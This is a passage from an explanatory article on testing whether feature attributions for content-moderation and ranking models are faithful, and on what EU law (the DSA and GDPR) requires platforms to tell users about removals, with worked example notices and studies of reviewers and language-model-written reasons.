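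These experiments used only images, but anyone testing a moderation model must also choose whether to delete a word, mask it or substitute another. The safest approach is to try several replacements and trust a ranking only if it holds for all of them. It also helps for at least one replacement to differ from the attribution's own baseline, because a method that compares words with zeros has an advantage in a test that replaces them with zeros.

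Another test, ROAR (remove and retrain), masks the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the masked data, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does with random masking. Like the second copy of each model in Pandey and colleagues' benchmark, the new model has learned from inputs with gaps. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. But it has a serious drawback for explaining a decision, because it doesn't test the model that made the decision. If a ranker uses likes and ignores views, a correct attribution puts likes first. But a new model trained without likes can use views instead and be almost as accurate, so the correct attribution would appear to fail.

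### A large fall in confidence

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, ran a deletion test on hate-speech models. They used HateXplain and BullySent, a set of about 6,500 posts that mix Hindi and English. They trained a separate model for each of four explanation methods, with a penalty whenever the explanation differed from the words people had marked. Then they removed the words each method ranked highest, or all words above a cut-off, and measured the fall in confidence:

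| Method | HateXplain, top words | HateXplain, cut-off | BullySent, top words | BullySent, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Integrated Gradients had the largest falls in three of the four columns, between 0.72 and 0.82. Qureshi and colleagues write that this indicates "strong causal linkage". That is true in the narrow sense that removing the words caused the falls. But the phrase also suggests that the attributions identified what the decision depended on, which the test doesn't establish.

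The first problem is that the score depends on how many words are removed. The researchers tried lists of up to 25 words, more than the average HateXplain post contains, but kept LIME to fewer than ten. A cut-off can also remove far more words for one method than for another, which may be why Integrated Gradients scored 0.82 on BullySent with a cut-off but only 0.41 with a fixed number of words. *ERASER*'s random comparison would have helped, but the results table doesn't include one. If removing ten random words lowers confidence by 0.6, a fall of 0.7 is little evidence that the attribution is right. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting scores for the amount of information each method removes.

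The second problem is that each row is for a different model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that the highest and lowest possible deletion scores vary considerably between models, so comparing raw scores across models can mislead. Correcting for this variation changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods. So the 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and the 0.25 for LIME could partly reflect how easily each model loses confidence.

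Even in a well-controlled test, a fall in confidence would be evidence only about the removed words as a group. It would not show that each word mattered, that the attributions were the right size, or that the model had understood the hateful meaning. The result shows only that these models became much less confident without the words Integrated Gradients selected.

### Models with a known answer

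Deletion tests have no correct answer to compare an attribution with. Researchers can create a correct answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text in which researchers add known cue words to the training texts, check that the trained model uses them, and see whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. For a moderation model, an engineer could add a meaningless word to 1,000 harmless posts and label them all as violations. If adding the word to new posts raises their scores, the model has learned the shortcut, and a useful attribution method should rank the word near the top.

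The middle step matters because a model may ignore the planted word, in which case a low attribution would be correct. Heuss and colleagues didn't need this check in their hiring simulation because they wrote the model's formula themselves.

A method that passes this test can detect this kind of reliance in this kind of model. But one conspicuous word is easy to detect, so passing is weak evidence that the method will work on a sarcastic post whose meaning depends on the whole sentence. Knowing the model's formula also doesn't always determine the correct attribution. We can use the formula to catch a method that wrongly credits an unused feature, but not to decide whether the removed post's toxicity should get SHAP's 0.45 or Integrated Gradients' 0.5.

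### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that changes the model but not the input. The test replaces a neural network's learned weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or in progressively more layers, and recomputes the attributions. The weights hold what the model learned in training, so an explanation of the model should change when they do. If it doesn't, the attribution method may be responding mainly to the input, as a program that outlines objects in photographs would.

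Integrated Gradients generally passes the randomisation test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), once the last layer of an image model was randomised, the correlation between its attributions before and after fell almost to zero. Guided backpropagation, which alters gradients as they pass back through the network, failed the original test.

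That failure may be due to the task as much as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained models to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different results for trained and random models. In an ordinary photograph with one object, even a random network may respond most to the object because there is little else to respond to.

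The test can rule a method out, but passing it gives no reason to believe a particular attribution. A program that used the model's weights to generate random numbers would pass, since new weights would give new numbers, but its output would explain nothing. A related test is to shuffle the labels, retrain the model and check whether the attributions change. This also works for tree ensembles, which have no layers of weights to scramble.

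### Changing features inside a language model

Researchers with full access can also intervene on a model's internal activity. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that broke the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, each of which ideally represents one idea. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

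SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input then explained the probes' outputs. To measure real effects, the researchers increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far this moved the model towards "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word. They compared these effects with the attributions, averaged over 2,000 sentences, for 116 features. For the neural-network probe, the rank correlations were:

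| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 0.62 |
| SHAP and gradient × input | 0.42 |
| Size of SHAP attribution and size of effect | 0.28 |
| SHAP attribution and effect, including direction | −0.16 |

Some results will look significant by chance when many tests are run, so Xie and Al-Moubayed applied a statistical correction. Four of eight associations remained significant for the linear probe, and two of seven for the neural network. The four include only two distinct results, because three methods give identical attributions for a linear probe and one result is therefore counted three times. In a further check with ten random selections of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction, though samples of 20 are too small to detect a modest relationship reliably.

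The attributions were therefore only weakly related to the size of the effects and not reliably related to their direction. Explaining each sentence separately improved the agreement in direction somewhat, but for active features the correlation was still only 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the neural network.

SHAP may still have described the probes correctly, and its values for the linear probe were exact. But the effects came from GPT-2, which may not choose its next word using the same features that a probe uses to recognise a positive review. Explaining a surrogate for a moderation system has the same weakness, although in this study the researchers could measure the mismatch.

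It also shows why agreement between methods is weak evidence. With the linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed perfectly, but their attributions had a correlation of only −0.05 with the direction of the effects. All three explained the same probe using the same background data, so any error in those choices affected all of them. An engineer who runs SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the wrong output, or with the same misleading baseline, can get matching explanations that are equally unhelpful.

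Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested pairs of sentences with a known difference. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the internal features that had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, SHAP scored 0.52, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes across many features. A moderator should be cautious about using an attribution to find out how removing a word from a post changed its score.

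### Checking one ranking or moderation decision

Someone explaining one decision has an easier task than someone ranking methods, because they can run the stored model on exactly the changes they care about. Sarpong and Commey provide a checklist of ten things to report:

| Part of the report | Items |
|---|---|
| The question | model and output; features and how the display treats them; baseline |
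| The method | value function; path or sampling; axioms satisfied; approximation and random seeds |
| The evidence | randomisation check; faithfulness and stability measures; known weaknesses |

The checklist helps prevent vague claims, but completing it doesn't make an attribution correct. Its example, an invented report on a credit model, states that TreeSHAP has no sampling error, even though the calculation used 1,000 reference records and a different 1,000 would give slightly different values. The report also gives an infidelity of 0.012 with nothing to compare it with, and omits the stability measure that the checklist requires.

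For a ranking or moderation decision, the following procedure covers the most important items and adds a direct test:

1. State the output. Record the model version, whether the explanation concerns a probability, log-odds, a position or a removal, and the threshold or ranking rules in force. For the removed post, the output is the score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7. For a ranked post, keep the other candidates and their scores too.
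2. State the baseline, the value function and the background data. For the removed post these are t = r = 0 and interventional SHAP, with no background data beyond that one baseline. Say how the software grouped the features and whether it hid any negative attributions.
3. Repeat the run with new random seeds and new background samples. If likes and views swap places between runs, report them as tied. If a second method disagrees, first check that it explains the same output with the same features and baseline, then increase the number of samples or steps. Sarpong and Commey would call it a real disagreement only if it survives these checks.
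4. Change the top features and run the model again. Change them separately and together, use more than one realistic replacement, and record both the score and the decision. For a ranked post, sort the stored list again and apply the later rules. Make similar changes to some lower-ranked features for comparison.
5. Report failures, including changes that had no effect and baselines that gave a different answer.

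The comparison with lower-ranked features in step 4 can reveal important factors that a list of reasons omits. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan model that adds 4 to the log-odds of default when a short credit history and heavy use of credit occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a list of the top two reasons names only missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting any other single factor. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

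Changing features together matters because testing them separately can make each seem unimportant. In "You stupid idiot", removing either insult lowers the score by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.80.

Step 4 shows that the removed post would have stayed up without any reports. Reducing the report rate to 0.9 lowers the score only to 0.86, so the platform would still have removed the post. The report should include both results, along with the attributions from any other baselines the engineer tried. Publishing only the attributions from the baseline t = 1, r = 0 would hide toxicity's part in the removal.

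## What can the person affected be told?

An engineer can rerun a stored model, but a person whose post was removed usually sees only a notice. EU law specifies what that notice must contain, and a feature attribution can supply very little of that information.

### Reasons for a removal or demotion

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a hosting service, such as a social network, removes or demotes something because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must cover:

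- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a formal notice of illegal content
- any use of automation to find the content or make the decision
- the law or rule the platform relied on, and why the content breaks it
- the ways to challenge the decision

The reasons must be specific enough for the person to challenge the decision. Except on small platforms, users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, so software alone can't make them. Users can also go to court or to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding.

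Article 17 doesn't mention scores, features or weights. An attribution might form part of the facts behind a decision, but a list of weighted words that doesn't cite a rule would not satisfy the article.

The duty applies only when the platform acts against illegal or rule-breaking content. If a ranker puts a post far down the feed because it predicts few likes, the author gets no statement of reasons, even if the post loses as many readers as it would after a demotion. Under Article 27, the author is entitled only to general information. Platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

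For the earlier ranker, which scores posts as 5 × freshness + 2 × affinity, the platform would have to name both features and explain why freshness counts for more. With a more complicated ranker, attributions averaged over many posts could help identify the main criteria, as long as the platform groups features such as likes and views that swap places after retraining. Attributions can't show why some criteria count for more, because that depends on what the company wants the feed to do. Article 27 doesn't entitle post A's author to learn that affinity put A below B.

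Article 27 also covers users' choices between ranking options. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled on how hard it was for Facebook and Instagram users to find and permanently select a feed without profiling. Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). The change gives users more control over their feed but doesn't tell them why a particular post ranked where it did.

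### Explaining an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how her score was calculated. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

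The Court of Justice held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual is therefore an acceptable form of explanation but not a required one, and the ruling doesn't endorse any attribution method. Still, telling the author of the removed post that it would have stayed up with a report rate below 0.5 is much closer to what the Court suggested than telling them that reports contributed 0.25.

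A company can't refuse to explain simply because the answer contains a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A platform that keeps its removal threshold secret from authors might still have to show it to a judge.

The ruling isn't limited to credit, and the DSA leaves the GDPR in force, so the ruling can apply to platforms. But it covers only decisions that involve no human judgment and have legal or similarly significant effects. If software alone removed the example post, the removal meets the first condition, but losing one rude comment probably isn't significant enough to meet the second. Someone who loses an account they depend on for income has a stronger case.

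Dutch courts have already applied these GDPR rights to account restrictions. X's software flagged a tweet by the legal academic Danny Mekić as possibly breaching its child-abuse policy, and X restricted his account's visibility without telling him. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X to disclose the factors in the automated decision. The next day, 5 July 2024, the same court awarded him damages under the DSA. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first ruling on hidden restrictions and Article 17. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent found that Meta had also broken the GDPR by not disclosing automated decision-making and its logic.

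On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give a user extensive access to their personal data after a temporary, automated account restriction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). The Amsterdam rulings concern whole accounts, so they leave open whether removing a single post is significant enough.

Ranking could eventually come under the same rules. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) were open for public consultation until October 2025. According to PPC Land's *European Data Protection Board clarifies DSA compliance for marketers*, they treat algorithmic curation as a possible automated decision under the GDPR when it significantly affects users. If so, a business that depends on its place in a feed might be entitled to an individual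 explanation, which Article 27 of the DSA doesn't provide.

### Two notices for one removed post

Suppose the text of the removed post was "Only a stupid idiot would defend this council." A text classifier produced the toxicity estimate of 1, and the report rate was also 1. Replacing the insults with a neutral placeholder, while keeping the reports, gives these results:

| Words replaced | Toxicity | Score | Decision |
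|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | removed |
| "stupid" | 0.9 | 0.81 | removed |
| "idiot" | 0.85 | 0.77 | removed |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.33 | stays up |

If the two insults are the only features, SHAP attributes 0.475 of the toxicity estimate to "idiot" and 0.425 to "stupid". These numbers answer only some of the questions the author might have:

| What the author may ask | Does an attribution help? | Where to find the answer |
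|---|---|---|
| Which words raised the score? | Yes, compared with a stated baseline | Attribution, checked with new runs |
| Did reports matter? | Partly, but it can't show why people reported the post | Attribution and report records |
| What would have kept the post up? | It suggests what to test | New runs of the stored system |
| Which rule did the post break, and how? | No | The policy and a judgment about the post |
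| Why is the threshold 0.7? | No | Records of how the platform chose it |
| Did a person review the post? | No | The case log |

A platform that wanted to make the most of the attribution might send this notice:

> We removed your post because it was hate speech. Our AI understood it as an attack on other members, and the community agreed. The word "idiot" caused 48% of the decision. Without it, your post would still be online.

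Nearly everything in this notice goes beyond the evidence. The classifier estimated toxicity, which is not the same as finding hate speech, and the reports could have come from an organised campaign. The 48 per cent is a share of the toxicity estimate, not of the decision. The last sentence is false, because the post scores 0.77 without "idiot". The notice also leaves out the specific rule, whether a person reviewed the post and how to appeal.

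A more careful notice would combine the tests with the platform's own records:

> We removed your post for all users indefinitely. We believe it breaks Rule 4, which bans insulting people for their opinions, because it calls anyone who defends the council a "stupid idiot". Our software found and removed the post after users reported it. We did not receive a formal notice of illegal content, and none of our staff reviewed the post before its removal. The software used the text of your post and the rate of user reports. We ran it again on altered versions and found that it would have left the post up if the text had contained neither insult, or if nobody had reported it. Replacing only one insult would not have changed the result. You can appeal for free within six months, and qualified staff will supervise the decision. You can also go to a certified dispute-settlement body or to court.

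This version contains no SHAP values. The attribution helped an engineer choose which words to test, and the author gets the results. The notice also gives the author something to contest, such as the use of the number of reports to decide whether a post is an insult. One drawback is that people who organise reporting campaigns can learn from the notice that their campaigns work. A platform could reasonably give fewer details about reports in the notice and more to the people who decide the appeal.

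### When the dispute is about the rule

Even a perfect account of the words that moved a score may not address the objection of the post's author. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) examines 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Arab users supplied the posts, and ten other Arab annotators judged each one. In about 60 per cent of the judgments, the annotators found no breach of Facebook's standards, and in 71 per cent they saw no need for moderation at all. Users chose which posts to submit, so these figures don't measure Facebook's overall error rate, but they show a wide gap between its decisions and these annotators' reading of the rules.

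Magdy and colleagues also describe Facebook's ban on posts containing "shahid", usually translated as "martyr". In July 2024, the company said it had lifted the ban except for posts that broke its rules in other ways. For a post removed under the old policy, an attribution giving all the credit to "shahid" could have been faithful. The person who wrote the post would probably have known already that the word was the reason, and wanted to argue that it shouldn't be banned.

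### Do highlighted words change people's minds?

Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024), in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, tested highlights from Integrated Gradients on 114 people. Each person read 20 sentences, ten that a model had classified as racist and ten as misogynistic, and rated their agreement with the classification on a seven-point scale. They rated each sentence again after seeing an explanation. One group of 38 saw highlighted words, another saw a list of the words most relevant across the training data, and a third saw both.

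None of the explanations had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of highlighted words was −0.22 (standard error 0.63), so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The researchers chose the group size to detect a large effect. Many of the sentences were also blatantly offensive, and one participant said the language made the answers obvious.

The order of the questions also matters, because everyone gave a rating before seeing the explanation and people may not like to change an answer they have just given. A moderator who sees the highlights from the start has no earlier answer to stick to, so the study can't rule out an effect on moderators.

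Some participants used the highlights to criticise the model. One called them "strangely unfocused", and another noticed that the model had missed the racial meaning of "big lipped". Only four comments concerned the model's accuracy, but they suggest highlights may be more useful for finding a classifier's mistakes than for persuading people that it is right.

Earlier research reviewed by Freitas dos Santos and colleagues is similarly mixed. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Arora and colleagues, explanations of individual reviews did not help people predict the model's answers, but a general overview of the words the model relied on did help them edit reviews to lower its confidence. A platform might therefore help authors more by describing what usually influences its classifier than by highlighting words in a single post, though such a description would also help people who want to evade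 the classifier.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write the part of the notice that names the rule and explains why the post breaks it, which an attribution can't provide. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models Bluesky's moderation policy and tested them on 4,000 posts from the platform. On a random sample, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. For posts that Bluesky had already moderated, they also asked the models for a short justification and the relevant policy passages.

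Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited each rule at similar rates when they chose the same label (a correlation of 0.82) and at less similar rates when they chose different labels (0.58). Each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited. The citations fit the decisions, which helps an author know what to argue against. But two models can cite the same rule without either having used it to reach its decision, since a model could react to a slur and then find a suitable rule to cite.

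The written reason therefore needs its own test of faithfulness. Suppose a language model received the report rate along with the example post, and explained the removal only by the insult. An engineer could replace the insult, remove the reports and delete Rule 4 from the instructions, one change at a time. If the model keeps the post up when the reports are removed, its explanation left out a factor that affected the decision. The result of deleting the rule is harder to interpret, because another rule may also cover insults.

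*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) separates the decision from the explanation. Several small language models, each trained on a different Reddit community or type of violation, vote on whether to remove a comment. GPT-4o then writes an explanation for human moderators. The researchers checked the explanations by hand and found that they reliably reflected the steps of the decision. Unlike a free-form reason, such an explanation can be checked against the recorded votes and weights. But the record doesn't show why each small model voted as it did, so if GPT-4o adds that a comment was removed for its sarcasm, that part is still a guess.

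### Showing attributions to trained reviewers

Attributions seem more useful to trained reviewers than to authors. A reviewer can learn what the baseline means, read the whole conversation and compare many cases. If "Muslim" has a large attribution in many harmless posts, a reviewer can report a fault in the classifier that no single author could see.

Reviewers may anchor on the highlights, starting from the marked words and adjusting too little for the rest of the post. If "idiot" is in bright red, a reviewer may miss that the user was quoting someone else's insult, and so uphold the classifier's mistake. The coders in the audit of commercial moderation services, who also saw SHAP values, ran the same risk.

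As a simple precaution, a platform can have reviewers read the post and record a verdict before they see any highlights. Reviewers can then check the highlights for something they missed or report a problem with the classifier. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues used this order, and their participants' ratings hardly changed. Those participants were crowdworkers, so a platform should test the procedure on its own staff by randomly assigning appeals to reviewers who see highlights first, last or not at all. It could then compare how often each group upholds removals that a separate panel, working without highlights, considers wrong.
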